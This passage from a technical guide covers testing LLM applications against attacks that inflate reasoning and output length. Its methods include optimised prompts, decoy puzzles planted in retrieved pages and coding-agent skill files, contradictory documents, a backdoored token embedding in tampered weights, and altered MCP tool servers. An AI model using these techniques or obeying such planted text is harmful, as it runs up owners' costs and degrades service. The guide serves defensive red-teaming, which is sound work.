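The other two parts probably help, but it is unclear how much. Halving the weight on L₂ gave 7,323 tokens, fewer than removing L₂ altogether. If L₂ helps, there is no obvious reason why reducing its weight should be worse than removing it, so some of these differences may come from luck in individual searches. The paper also compares weights on the same model and problems that produced its headline figure, and it uses the weights that did best there.

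*Chatter Attack* also gives a theoretical reason for the design. A reply's average length is at least the probability of the opening phrase multiplied by the average length of replies that begin with it. If the opening appears 80% of the time and the stopping probability never exceeds 1 in 10,000 afterwards, the earlier formula gives an average of at least about 6,400 tokens under a 16,000-token cap. The arithmetic is sound, but the experiments have to establish the argument's assumption that more attention to the opening makes stopping less likely for every continuation the model might write.

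The name "self-doubt" is also too generous for some of the output. In the paper's printed example, the question is a one-step calculation of a babysitter's pay. The model begins with the target phrase, then tries to interpret the nonsense words in the optimised string as if they described a puzzle, and continues until it reaches the cap of 16,384 tokens. This is unbounded drift rather than overthinking because the reply has left the task, even though it doesn't repeat itself word for word.

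Like Engorgio, the method weakens as randomness increases, though it starts from a higher temperature. R1-7b's average fell to 8,356 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and rose to 14,984 at 0.2. Storing a model's weights in fewer bits, as operators often do to save memory, also weakens the attack, which averaged 9,599 tokens with 4-bit weights. A white-box test on a full-precision copy may therefore overstate the problem on a compressed live model.

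According to the paper, the method is less effective on conversational models that do not reason at length before answering. A loss based on the end-of-sequence token is the better first choice for those models, but there is better evidence for using a short opening target on reasoning models.

### Gradient search against Bayesian search

*Chatter Attack* also tests a search that needs no gradients from the target model. It starts by measuring the loss for some random strings. From these it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the loss of an untried string from the losses of similar strings, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Strings count as similar when their tokens have similar embeddings. The search then picks the string with the highest value of

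**μ + 2σ**

where μ is the predicted value of −L and σ is the uncertainty. The first term favours strings that look good, and the second favours regions the search has not yet explored. The software tries random replacements around the chosen string, measures the loss of both the original and the improved version, and adds the results to its data before choosing again.

On R1-7b, this search reached 7,847 tokens, or 18.5 times the ordinary length. Random replacement alone reached 1,532, and the Bayesian search without local replacements around each chosen string reached 5,216. Gradient search did even better, but how much better depends heavily on the model and the problems.

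| Model and problems | Ordinary reply (tokens) | Gradient search | Bayesian search |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7b, grade-school maths | 424 | 13,346 (31.5×) | 7,847 (18.5×) |
| R1-7b, high-school maths | 1,271 | 9,578 (7.5×) | 6,661 (5.2×) |
| gpt-oss-20b, grade-school maths | 253 | 1,980 (7.8×) | 1,183 (4.7×) |
| gpt-oss-20b, high-school maths | 390 | 1,893 (4.9×) | 2,439 (6.3×) |
| QwQ-32b, grade-school maths | 991 | 3,298 (3.3×) | 3,150 (3.2×) |
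| QwQ-32b, high-school maths | 3,007 | 5,303 (1.8×) | 4,800 (1.6×) |

The headline factors of 31.5 and 18.5 both come from the table row most favourable to the attack. On QwQ-32b, which is larger and already writes long replies, neither search did much more than triple the length, and the two performed about equally. On the high-school problems, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b produced longer replies under the Bayesian search than under the gradient search. A tester with the weights should start with gradients, but has good reason to try the Bayesian search if the gradient search stalls.

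The Bayesian search needs the model's output probabilities, although the paper describes it as black-box. L₁ requires the probability of the target phrase, and L₃ requires the full distribution over next tokens. The paper replaces L₂, which would require the model's attention weights, with another measure based on probabilities. Many commercial APIs return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, or for none, so a tester who sees only text and token counts could not compute this loss as written.

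Even so, the paper reports results from the commercial API of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model. Replies to grade-school problems became about 12 times as long, growing from 240 tokens to 2,860. On three harder sets of tasks, where ordinary replies were already long, they became 2.5 to 3.3 times as long.

### When the attack changes the model itself

In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimized a single embedding, rather than the text of a prompt, to keep a reasoning model from finishing. They trained it to maximize the average probability of words such as "Wait" and "But" immediately after the punctuation that ends a reasoning step. When they placed the embedding in front of 50 maths problems, every reply reached the 4,000-token limit, compared with 2% without it.

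However, an embedding is a list of numbers, and a user can only type tokens. When the researchers replaced their embedding with that of the nearest real token, the effect disappeared. They tried adding noise during training so that the embedding would tolerate some displacement, moving it to the nearest real token every 300 steps, and measuring distance in other ways. None of these worked, because the nearest real token was always too far away.

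Engorgio also works with blended embeddings, but its blends consist of real tokens, whereas the Deadlock embedding could be any list of numbers. Engorgio's blending weights tend to settle on one token at each position. Dong and colleagues found that even halfway through the search, the most likely real tokens did only slightly worse than the blend.

The researchers solved this by writing the embedding into the model, replacing that of a rarely used token. In all four models they tested, every prompt containing that token then produced a reply that ran to the limit. An ordinary API user cannot make this change, so the 100% success rate doesn't show what a typed prompt can achieve. The risk comes from tampered models, because somebody could publish an altered copy of a popular open model, wait for a company to deploy it, and then send the trigger.

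A company that downloads its models should therefore check that the files match the original developer's release. Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to reveal this kind of tampering, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The Deadlock work by Zhang and colleagues shows that testers searching for prompts should count a result only after they have converted it to text, processed that text with the model's own tokeniser and generated real replies.

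### Using an open model as a stand-in

A tester without access to the target model's weights can run the search on an open model and send the resulting prompts to the target. Published results show how much of their effect carries over.

| Searched on | Tried on | Ordinary reply (tokens) | Transferred prompt | Search on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Koala | 358 | 504 (1.4×) | 1,024 |
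| LLaMA-2-7B | Orca | 286 | 644 (2.3×) | 908 |
| Koala | Alpaca | 179 | 646 (3.6×) | 954 |
| Vicuna | Koala | 358 | 989 (2.8×) | 1,024 |
| R1-7b | DeepSeek-R1 | 854 | 1,060 (1.2×) | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | o3 | 363 | 798 (2.2×) | – |

The first four rows show Engorgio prompts under a limit of 1,024 tokens. Koala, Alpaca and Vicuna are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, and Orca is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-2. Dong and colleagues report that prompts moved from an original model to its fine-tuned relative produced outputs roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times the ordinary length. Prompts transferred better between two fine-tuned relatives, perhaps because both had learned to answer in a similar style. The token limit also lowers the figures in the last column, so the real loss from transfer may be larger than the table shows.

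The last two rows come from *Chatter Attack* and concern grade-school maths. The strings that lengthened R1-7b's replies by a factor of 31.5 added only about a quarter to those of DeepSeek-R1, the model whose output R1-7b learned from, and the margins of error overlap, so even that increase is doubtful. Strings found using gpt-oss-20b transferred better to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, lengthening its replies by factors of 1.9 to 2.7 over three sets of problems. In both cases the stand-in and the target came from the same company, and a stand-in from an unrelated family would probably do worse.

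An open stand-in is clearly worth using when the closed target is a fine-tuned version of a known open model, as many companies' models are. The tester can search on the original and send the best prompts to the target. Anyone who later gets access to the target's weights can also start a new search from those prompts. When Dong and colleagues started a new search from a prompt they had found on the original model, the fine-tuned model reached the limit more often in all six comparisons.

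A stand-in also makes sense when queries to the target are expensive or restricted. The 192,000 tests in a Chatter search run on the tester's own hardware, and only the best few dozen strings need to go to the provider. The tester should also send some random strings of the same length. Random nonsense can confuse a model and lengthen its reply, so an optimised string has transferred only if it lengthens replies more than the random strings do.

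For a large commercial model of unknown origin, the evidence justifies spending at most a day on transferred prompts. A tester can reasonably hope that they will increase the cost of a response by a factor of about 2, but simply asking for a detailed answer may do as much. If the transferred prompts fail, the target may still be vulnerable to prompts that a search on the target itself would find.

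## Searching through the API alone

The cheapest black-box test is to send a fixed set of plain prompts, which requires no search. Comparing the results of a later search with these results shows whether the search found anything worse than an ordinary user might type.

### A fixed set of plain prompts

The set should include requests for long answers and problems that take a lot of reasoning. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) published nine types of request for long answers, with more than 300 prompts of each type. They ran 100 prompts of each type four times on nine models, with output capped at 5,000 tokens.

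| Effect on length | Types of request |
|---|---|
| Replies reached the cap most often | A stated, very large length or number of items; text that takes many tokens for each visible character |
| Many very long replies | Reproducing a long public-domain text; writing without end; a list with several layers of detail for each item |
| Moderately long replies | Converting a text to another format; listing everything in a vast category; role-play between characters; showing every step of a procedure |

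A prompt can also ask for a long reply by stating its length. A list of 2,000 items at 15 tokens each needs 30,000 tokens. The model is doing what the user asked, so such a reply is neither overthinking nor drift, but the owner still has to decide whether the application should produce replies that long.

Refusals can still be expensive. When users asked for everything in a vast category, the models refused between 45% and 93% of the time, often briefly. But on the two most expensive types of request, several models refused and then wrote almost up to the cap, adding long explanations or doing part of the task. The tester should therefore judge refusals by their token counts too.

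The 5,000-token cap makes comparisons between models unreliable. GPT-5's ordinary replies averaged 1,933 tokens, so their length could increase by a factor of at most 2.6, while Claude Sonnet's averaged 310 and could increase by a factor of 16. The cap also makes results look more consistent than they are, because four replies that all stop at 5,000 tokens show no variation.

A prompt that is expensive on one model may be cheap on another. Feiglin and colleagues compared the lengths of different models' replies to the same prompts. The correlation was about 0.7 between two Llama models but only 0.23 between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Upgrading to a new version of a model can therefore change which prompts are expensive, so the tester needs to run the whole set again after an upgrade.

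The published prompts were also run with only a one-line standing instruction. A support chatbot whose instructions restrict it to one company's products may refuse to write a thousand quiz questions but agree to describe every setting of every product. The tester should therefore rewrite each type of request to suit the application. Feiglin and colleagues had GPT-4o write their prompts from a definition of each type, five to eight good examples, and three or four near misses. The same method would work here.

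School mathematics competitions are a good source of problems that take a lot of reasoning. *ReasoningBomb* reports results on ten models for the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American competition. Replies averaged 11,926 tokens, compared with 1,158 for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Problems from more recent competitions would be better, because newer models may have been trained on the 2024 problems.

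Problems with a necessary fact missing are also easy to add to a test. In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested models on a set of these that other researchers had written by hand. Over ten trials on each of three sets of maths problems, removing a fact made replies 3.6 to 5.6 times as long on average. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote slightly shorter replies to the incomplete versions of the easier problems.

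Ten prompts of each of the nine types, plus 30 competition problems, make 120 prompts. If the tester runs each prompt three times under a 16,000-token cap, the output costs at most $58 per path at the hypothetical price used earlier, $10 per million output tokens.

### Propose, run, score and select

An automated search proposes some prompts, sends them to the target, scores the replies, and repeats the process with new prompts based on the best ones. The methods differ mainly in how they propose prompts. The simplest way, which a method called POT uses, is to have a second language model rewrite the prompt after seeing the target's reply.

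The score is normally the number of output tokens, and the tester should also note which replies stopped at the cap.

Every score depends partly on chance, because the same prompt can get replies of different lengths. *ReasoningBomb* ran each prompt three times and measured the variation as half the gap between the longest and shortest replies. This averaged 16% of the mean length for the paper's own prompts and 43% for those of AutoDoS, an older method. With variation of 43%, a search that runs each prompt once will often keep a prompt that happened to get a long reply and discard one whose replies are longer on average.

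### Evolving a broken problem

Wang and colleagues propose prompts with a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the best candidates in each generation to produce the next one. Theirs is hierarchical because it can change a problem's final question or its individual premises:

1. A language model splits each of ten ordinary maths problems into a list of premises and a final question.
2. The search sends each problem to the target and scores the reply.
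3. It keeps the highest-scoring problems and picks other parents at random, favouring those with higher scores.
4. It usually combines two parents by exchanging either their final questions or one premise from each.
5. It sometimes deletes a premise, or copies one in from another problem.
6. The resulting problems form the next generation, and the search returns to step 2.

After a few generations, a problem about flowers may end with a question about stationery. A sensible reply would point out the mismatch in one sentence, but a reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens trying to make sense of the problem. The starting population and five generations require about 60 queries.

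The score combines length with signs of hesitation:

**f = α × (length score) + (1 − α) × (hesitation score)**

The hesitation score is based on how often words such as "wait" and "maybe" appear in the model's reasoning. Both this score and the length score measure how many standard deviations a reply is above the average for its generation. Wang and colleagues found that setting α to 0.7 produced replies two to three times as long as setting it to 1, which scores replies on length alone.

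Counting hesitation words probably helps, but how much is uncertain. Two tests of the length-only score on the same competition problems averaged 6,258 and 15,611 tokens. The tests may have used different models, but a gap that large suggests a single run is weak evidence for any particular setting. If the provider hides the reasoning text, the tester can only count hesitation words in the visible answer or rely on length alone.

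The paper's headline result is a 26.1-fold increase in reply length, for DeepSeek-R1 on competition maths. It compares the longest reply after the search (12,206 tokens) with the longest ordinary reply (467 tokens). The averages give a factor of about 25, because DeepSeek-R1's ordinary replies in that run averaged only 355 tokens. In another of the paper's experiments, the same model's ordinary replies to problems from the same set averaged 1,259 tokens, which would make the increase in average length sevenfold.

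| Model | Easy word problems | Grade-school maths | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.8× | 12.0× | 24.8× |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 8.6× | 5.3× | 3.6× |
| o3 | 14.0× | 3.8× | 3.9× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3× | 1.9× | 4.2× |

These factors, calculated from average lengths, come from one run each. Wang and colleagues later ran ten trials with different starting problems, which provide better evidence than the single runs. The average increases were between 8 and 11 times. The replies were also two to three times as long as those to the handwritten problems with missing facts, which justified using 60 queries for the search.

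It also worked outside mathematics, though less well. The average reply became 5.9 times as long for coding tasks, 3.9 times for science questions and 3.2 times for open-ended conversation.

For a tester with a fixed number of queries, evolving a small population over many generations seems better than evolving a large one over few. Five problems evolved for 20 generations reached an average of 9,650 tokens, while 30 problems evolved for five generations reached only 6,107, even though they used more queries. Another ten generations added almost nothing to the smaller population's average.

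Wang and colleagues also ran the search on a stand-in, Qwen3-14B, an open model small enough to run on one good graphics card, and tried the best prompts on other models. Across four larger models and three sets of problems, the prompts multiplied average output length by a median of a little over 3 and a minimum of 1.7. The strings from white-box searches typically lengthened the output of commercial models by a factor of about 2 or less. A readable but broken problem may transfer better because it lengthens different models' outputs for the same reason.

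### Expanding a request, or searching a smaller space

AutoDoS builds a prompt as a tree, starting with one request and adding branches that give the reply more to cover. It uses the target's responses to decide how to refine the prompt. The prompts are long, averaging 5,215 tokens in the *ReasoningBomb* tests. Replies averaged 11,585 tokens over ten models, about the same as for the competition problems.

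On models that reason before answering, only about 1,200 of those tokens were reasoning. AutoDoS mostly produces long visible answers, which makes it a useful test for applications that write reports or use models without separate reasoning. Results ranged from 2,682 tokens on DeepSeek-V3 to 32,285 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where AutoDoS did better than the paper's own method.

*ReasoningBomb* counts the long prompts as a serious weakness, because AutoDoS gets only 2.2 output tokens per input token. That ratio matters little to whoever pays the bill, because at the invented prices 5,215 input tokens cost about 1 cent and 11,585 output tokens cost about 12 cents. However, an application that limits messages to 1,000 tokens would block such a prompt.

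Wang and colleagues compared AutoDoS with their genetic search on the same three sets of maths problems. The genetic search averaged 5% and 13% more tokens than AutoDoS on the two easier sets. On competition maths, it averaged 25,419 tokens to AutoDoS's 11,207. The comparison may favour the genetic search, because its result on grade-school maths is identical to one the paper reports elsewhere for 30 generations instead of the usual five.

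ThinkTrap searches over numbers instead of words. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens and a model represents each one with 4,000 numbers. The prompt is then a point in an 80,000-dimensional space, which is far too large to explore by trial and error. ThinkTrap restricts the search to a much smaller space, perhaps one with a few dozen dimensions in this example. It picks a point, converts it to text, sends the text to the target and uses the response to choose the next point. It needs neither gradients nor the output probabilities that Chatter's Bayesian search requires.

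ThinkTrap's prompts may not make much sense. Wang and colleagues describe them as hard to read, while *ReasoningBomb* lists them among prompts that could pass for natural language. Neither paper reran ThinkTrap alongside its own method, so neither shows which works best under the same conditions. A tester who has already tried readable prompts could use ThinkTrap to look for a different kind of weakness, but it is not the obvious method to try first.

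### Why success slows the search

All these searches measure the target's replies, so they become slower and more expensive as they find inputs that produce longer replies. At $10 per million output tokens, 1,000 queries with 10,000-token replies cost $100. If replies grow to 30,000 tokens, the next 1,000 queries cost $300. Under a rate limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute, the first batch takes at least an hour and 40 minutes and the second at least five hours.

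*ReasoningBomb* timed seven prompts of increasing strength on a 32-billion-parameter model, using a server with eight A100 data-centre processors. The weakest prompt took 23 seconds and the strongest took 191.

A tester can spend less by searching in two stages. If the live cap is 16,000 tokens, the first stage might use a cap of 4,000, so 1,000 queries would cost at most $40 in output. Rerunning the best 50 prompts under the live cap would add at most $8. Running all 1,000 under the live cap could cost up to $160.

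With a lower cap, the search can't distinguish between prompts whose replies reach it, so the tester has to raise the cap once a large share of candidates reach it.

### Training a model to write the prompts

*ReasoningBomb* trains a language model to write short puzzles and uses a small neural network to predict how much reasoning each puzzle will cause, so the search doesn't need to run the target. The tester needs an open reasoning model as a stand-in, but only API access to the target.

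The first step is to train the predictor. An untrained generator, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, writes 1,000 puzzles. The stand-in, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, solves them under a cap of 16,384 tokens. The predictor then learns to estimate the length of the stand-in's reasoning from its internal values at the last token of the puzzle, before the reply begins.

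The generator then goes through two stages of training. In the first, it learns from 100 example puzzles to stay within a length limit of 128, 256 or 512 tokens, with a separate generator for each limit. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes those with higher scores more likely. The generator writes puzzles in groups of eight, and a puzzle's score is

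**R = (ℓ − 6) / 2 + w × (1 − s)**

Here ℓ is the natural logarithm of the predicted reasoning length plus one, and s is the puzzle's average similarity to the other seven, where 1 means identical. The weight w is 1. Any puzzle over the length limit scores zero. A further penalty applies when the generator's output differs too much from what it would have written before this stage, which keeps the puzzles in natural language.

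Without the similarity term, the generator wrote almost the same puzzle every time, which would give the tester only one finding, however high the puzzle scored. The average similarity was 0.99, and adding the term lowered it to 0.54. Doubling the predicted length adds about 0.35 to the score, the same as reducing the similarity by 0.35.

### What the trained generator achieved

The best version, with a limit of 256 tokens, led to an average of 18,759 output tokens across ten models. The average was 1,158 for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and 4,268 for SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations. The puzzles' average was about 16 times the SimpleQA average but only 4.4 times the SimpleBench average. The paper's summary figure of six to seven times compares the puzzles with the average of the two benchmarks.

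| Model | SimpleQA | AIME 2024 | Puzzles before training | Puzzles after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 15,721 | 21,538 |
| Kimi-K2 | 48 | 3,325 | 2,303 | 2,688 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 20,465 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,400 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 781 | 11,534 | 15,949 | 21,646 |
| Average of all ten models | 1,158 | 11,926 | 13,904 | 18,759 |

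On the models that reason before answering, the trained generator's puzzles used only 1.56 times as many reasoning tokens as the AIME 2024 problems, which are competition problems a student might paste in as homework. On Kimi-K2, which does not reason separately, the AIME problems produced longer replies than the puzzles.

Most of the effect also came without training. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B to write difficult puzzles with its reasoning mode off, the replies to those puzzles averaged 13,904 tokens. Training increased this by 35%. The paper emphasises a larger gain of 54%, which compares the trained generator with Qwen3-8B writing puzzles with its reasoning mode on. A tester can get 150 puzzles from a small open model in an afternoon, and most testers will never need the extra 35% from training.

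The results for commercial models are weaker evidence than those for open models. The researchers used only a tenth of each set of prompts to avoid burdening live services. They tested each commercial model on 15 puzzles, three AIME problems and one SimpleBench question, running each prompt three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview all date from the second half of 2025, and their makers have since released newer models. The results show that the method could work on commercial models of that period, but a tester can't use them to predict costs on current models.

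The caps also affected some results. The open models had an output cap of 32,768 tokens, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano averaged 32,530 output tokens on the puzzles with a 128-token limit, so almost every reply must have reached the cap.

### What the predictor's errors do to the search

The predictor's estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with real reasoning lengths on the puzzles it had learned from. On new puzzles the correlation was 0.56, both for the same stand-in model and for Qwen3-32B. Given two new puzzles, the predictor picked the one that caused longer reasoning 71% of the time.

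A search that relies on such estimates keeps some puzzles because they produce long replies and others because the predictor overestimates the length. If predicted and real lengths both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the 1% of puzzles with the longest predicted replies average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean prediction. With a correlation of 0.56 between predicted and real lengths, their real lengths average only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A tester who measured real replies would do as well by keeping the 17% of puzzles with the longest ones, or about one in six.

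Six real replies of 10,000 tokens cost 60 cents, so the predictor is useful only when the search has to score a very large number of puzzles. The method needs a predictor because it uses reinforcement learning, which has to score that many. The predictor also has an upfront cost, because training it required 1,000 complete replies from the stand-in.

*ReasoningBomb* reports a time of about 0.2 milliseconds per prediction. This probably excludes running the stand-in model, since the eight processors would take several milliseconds just to read its weights from memory. Even at a full second per puzzle, prediction would be far faster than waiting for a real reply.

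A bigger problem is that the reported correlations leave out every puzzle whose reasoning reached the 16,384-token cap. Those are the puzzles the search is meant to find, so nobody knows how well the predictor ranks them. The predictor may also become less accurate as training changes the kind of puzzle the generator writes. The tester should use predictions only to make a shortlist, then measure the actual cost of every puzzle on it.

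### Testing tools

A short script is enough to send a fixed set of prompts and record the results, but existing open-source tools can also do this. Three common choices are promptfoo, a program for testing prompts and applications; garak, a vulnerability scanner from Nvidia; and PyRIT, Microsoft's framework for red teaming. All three let testers add their own prompts and scoring rules. Security tests usually score a reply's content, so testers measuring cost can add a rule that scores the number of tokens used instead.

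Before relying on any of these tools, the tester should send a few prompts through it and compare its records with the provider's usage page. Like a test script, the tool may miscount hidden reasoning tokens or retries. It may also apply an output cap far below the live application's. It may even return a stored reply to a repeated prompt, which would make three runs look perfectly consistent.

### Choosing a method

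The costs in this table are upper limits for the target's output, at $10 per million tokens and a 16,000-token cap. They exclude the cost of the tester's own hardware.

| What the tester has | Purpose | Method | Cost at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | First test of a path, or a routine retest | Fixed set of 120 prompts, three runs each | $58 |
| API access and a small open model | A varied supply of hard prompts | 150 puzzles from an untrained generator, one run each | $24 |
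| API access with token counts | A worse input for one reasoning path | Genetic search, 60 to 155 queries | $10 to $25 |
| API access and an open reasoning model | A search with few queries to the target | Genetic search on the open model, then the best 20 prompts, three runs each | $10 |
| API access to a path that accepts long prompts | Very long visible answers | AutoDoS | 16 cents a query |
| API access, after readable prompts have failed | A different kind of weakness | ThinkTrap | 16 cents a query |
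| API access, several data-centre processors and time to train models | Many new prompts for repeated tests | Trained generator with a length predictor, then 150 puzzles, one run each | $24 |
| The target's weights | The most thorough search of one model | Gradient search | None |

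## Testing retrieved documents, tools and agent loops

Suppose a customer types a 20-token question into a support assistant. The assistant retrieves five help pages, looks up the order with a tool and uses a second model to check its reply. Together the models may read 10,000 tokens. A test that varies only the question leaves 9,980 of them unchanged, so it can't find an expensive help page or tool result. It can also miss the cost of repeated calls. An agent may call the model 50 times while working on one request, and an output cap limits only what the model writes in each call.

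Gu and colleagues distinguish the stage of a computation that comes to use a lot of compute from the channel through which an attacker reaches it. A typed prompt, a web page or a tool's reply might trigger the same long reasoning. An application that handles the typed prompt well may still be vulnerable to the other two, so the tester needs to try every channel.

An attacker who plants text in a document only has to do it once, and ordinary users then trigger it. Each user may send a single harmless question, so a limit on requests per user does little to prevent the attack. The attacker doesn't need an account with the application, only a place to leave text that the application will read, such as a public web page, a product review or a shared code repository.

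### Controlled fixtures in a closed copy

A fixture is a document, tool or message whose contents the tester controls. The tester should use fixtures only in a staging copy of the system with no connection to the outside world. Requests for web pages should return saved pages, and tool calls should go to stubs, small programs that return a prepared result without carrying out the action. Otherwise, a looping agent might send 50 real emails. Fixture documents also need their own search index, so that no customer's question retrieves them.

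For each source, the test has five steps:

1. The tester runs an ordinary task that uses the source and records its cost.
2. The tester adds a harmless control fixture and runs the task again.
3. The tester replaces the control with a test fixture of the same length and on the same subject, and leaves everything else unchanged.
4. The tester runs each version several times. The record should include whether a model read the fixture, how many tokens each model read and wrote, how many calls the agent made, and whether the final answer was correct.
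5. The tester deletes the fixture from the index, any caches and the agent's memory, then repeats the ordinary task to check that the cost has returned to normal.

The control is necessary because even a harmless 3,000-token page makes a request more expensive. A unique, meaningless string in each fixture lets the tester search the logs and see where the text went, for example into a summary or a message to another agent. Some of these fixtures should send an agent into a loop, so the test's external spending limit also needs to cap the number of calls.

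| Source | Test fixture | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved document | A page with a long problem in it, or with facts that contradict each other | A page of equal length on the same subject |
| File in a code repository | A project description with an unrelated problem in it | An ordinary project description |
| Tool result | A result 100 times the usual size | A result of the usual size |
| Tool that does not finish | A stub that always reports an error or a job still in progress | A stub that finishes on the first call |
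| Tool description | A description that demands unnecessary detail in every call | The original description |

A stub can also return suggestions for further lookups, as the poisoned source did in Forcepoint's simulation. Several of these fixtures imitate ordinary faults, so they are worth running even if every document and tool comes from inside the company.

### Documents with a problem in them

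*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) plants decoy problems in text that an application retrieves, along with a reason for the model to solve them before it answers the user. The model uses reasoning tokens on the decoys, which the user normally doesn't see, and then answers the original question.

The largest experiment used one general-purpose planted text on nine models. It included 100 questions each from SQuAD, which asks about short passages from Wikipedia, and FreshQA, which asks about facts that may change. Another 150 came from MuSR, a set of long stories that require several steps of reasoning. These are the results for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024:

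| Questions | Ordinary reasoning tokens | With decoy | Factor | Extra tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 7,280 | 100% → 100% |
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 6,580 | 91% → 95% |
| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 | 6,600 | 34% → 30% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 | 6,360 | 56% → 64% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 | 6,410 | 74% → 72% |

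The factor of 46 is the highest in the experiment because o1 normally reasons so little about SQuAD questions. The number of extra tokens hardly changes from row to row, because the decoy takes about the same amount of work to solve whatever the user asks. An owner should therefore budget for the extra tokens, which would cost about 7 cents per request at the invented prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

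The total bill also rises by less than the reasoning does, because it includes the input. The FreshQA requests already had more than 7,000 input tokens, so at these prices their cost would rise about fourfold, although reasoning rose 13-fold.

Answers usually stayed about as accurate as before, but accuracy fell from 100% to 90% on SQuAD for xAI's Grok, and from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries for Claude 3.7. With about 50 mysteries, the second drop amounts to seven answers, and some of that could be chance. A tester should score the answers, because wrong ones may alert users to the problem.

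A tedious puzzle is a better first choice of decoy for a test fixture than a famous theorem, because problems that are hard for people don't necessarily make models reason longest. Three reasoning models averaged 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku puzzle but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest when a task has many small steps that they can check, since each check is a chance to go back and try again.

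Planted text can work well on models other than the one it was developed on. Text developed on o1 made DeepSeek-R1 reason 12 times as long, slightly more than text developed on DeepSeek-R1 itself and far more than strings transferred from white-box searches. Text developed on the smaller o1-mini made o1 reason only 2.9 times as long, compared with 18.1 times for text developed on o1 itself. Text borrowed from another model is an easy first test, but its failure doesn't show that the application is safe.

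Kumar and colleagues also put decoys in files that coding agents read: project descriptions, source code and "skill" files, which tell an agent how to do a type of task. All the resulting programs passed their tests. The largest increase in reasoning was 12.7-fold, for the open-source agent OpenCode with a poisoned skill file.

They consider Anthropic's Claude Code more robust because a decoy in a project description raised its reasoning only from 225 to 319 tokens. But its output rose from 2,495 to 6,464 tokens in the same test, because the agents wrote extra files to work on the decoy. A tester who counted only reasoning tokens would have missed most of the increase.

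### Documents that contradict each other

A contradiction can make a model reason for longer, even when there is no separate problem to solve. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CODE* on retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. They planted documents that each gave several figures for the quantity the user had asked about, with a plausible reason for each figure. Each document also stated how many of the figures were true, but that number didn't fit the evidence.

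Three cooperating language-model agents produced these documents. The first designed the contradiction, and the second turned it into a fluent passage that the search would rank highly. The third repeatedly rewrote the passage's style and kept the version that made the target model generate the most reasoning tokens.

The experiment covered 200 questions from each of two collections, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with one planted document per question. These are the HotpotQA results:

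| Model | Ordinary reasoning tokens | With planted document | Factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 25 | 54% → 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 | 7,996 | 21 | 50% → 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 | 9,795 | 10 | 50% → 62% |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 | 3,376 | 8 | 72% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 | 10,721 | 7 | 57% → 72% |

On MuSiQue, the factors ranged from 5 to 22. At the hypothetical price, Qwen-Plus's reasoning would cost about 56 cents per question with the planted document and about 2 cents without it.

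The paper also reports a factor of 43 for Qwen-Plus on HotpotQA. That figure is the average of the per-question ratios, so questions that ordinarily get little reasoning can raise it a great deal. The factor of 25 is the ratio of the two average token counts, so it shows how much the total bill would grow.

Accuracy rose for every model on both collections, probably because the paper's planted documents include the reference value for the question among their conflicting figures. The results therefore show that an attacker who knows the answer can raise costs without making replies worse. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a planted document that contains only wrong figures.

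The contradiction itself caused most of the effect, and the style changes usually added less. Ordinary document collections often contain contradictions by accident, as when a company leaves last year's refund policy online beside the new one. A tester can make a realistic fixture from two such versions, without a three-agent system. Zhang and colleagues tested only contradictions built for the purpose, so natural ones may have a much smaller effect.

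The search retrieved the planted document every time in this experiment because each document targeted a known question. An outside attacker has to guess what people will ask. The tester should separately measure how often the search retrieves a planted document and how much the document costs once a model reads it. A page that adds 7 cents per retrieval costs $140 a day if 2% of an application's 100,000 daily questions retrieve it, but only 7 cents a day if one question does.

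### Tools that prolong the task

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server gives the agent a written description of each tool, receives the agent's calls and sends back results. The agent's model reads the descriptions and results, so whoever runs the server can influence what the agent does next.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered such servers to make tasks longer. They kept each tool's name and final result but changed its input descriptions and intermediate messages. The agent had to call the same tool several times, writing a long input each time, before the server returned the result. An automated search refined the wording for each tool and model.

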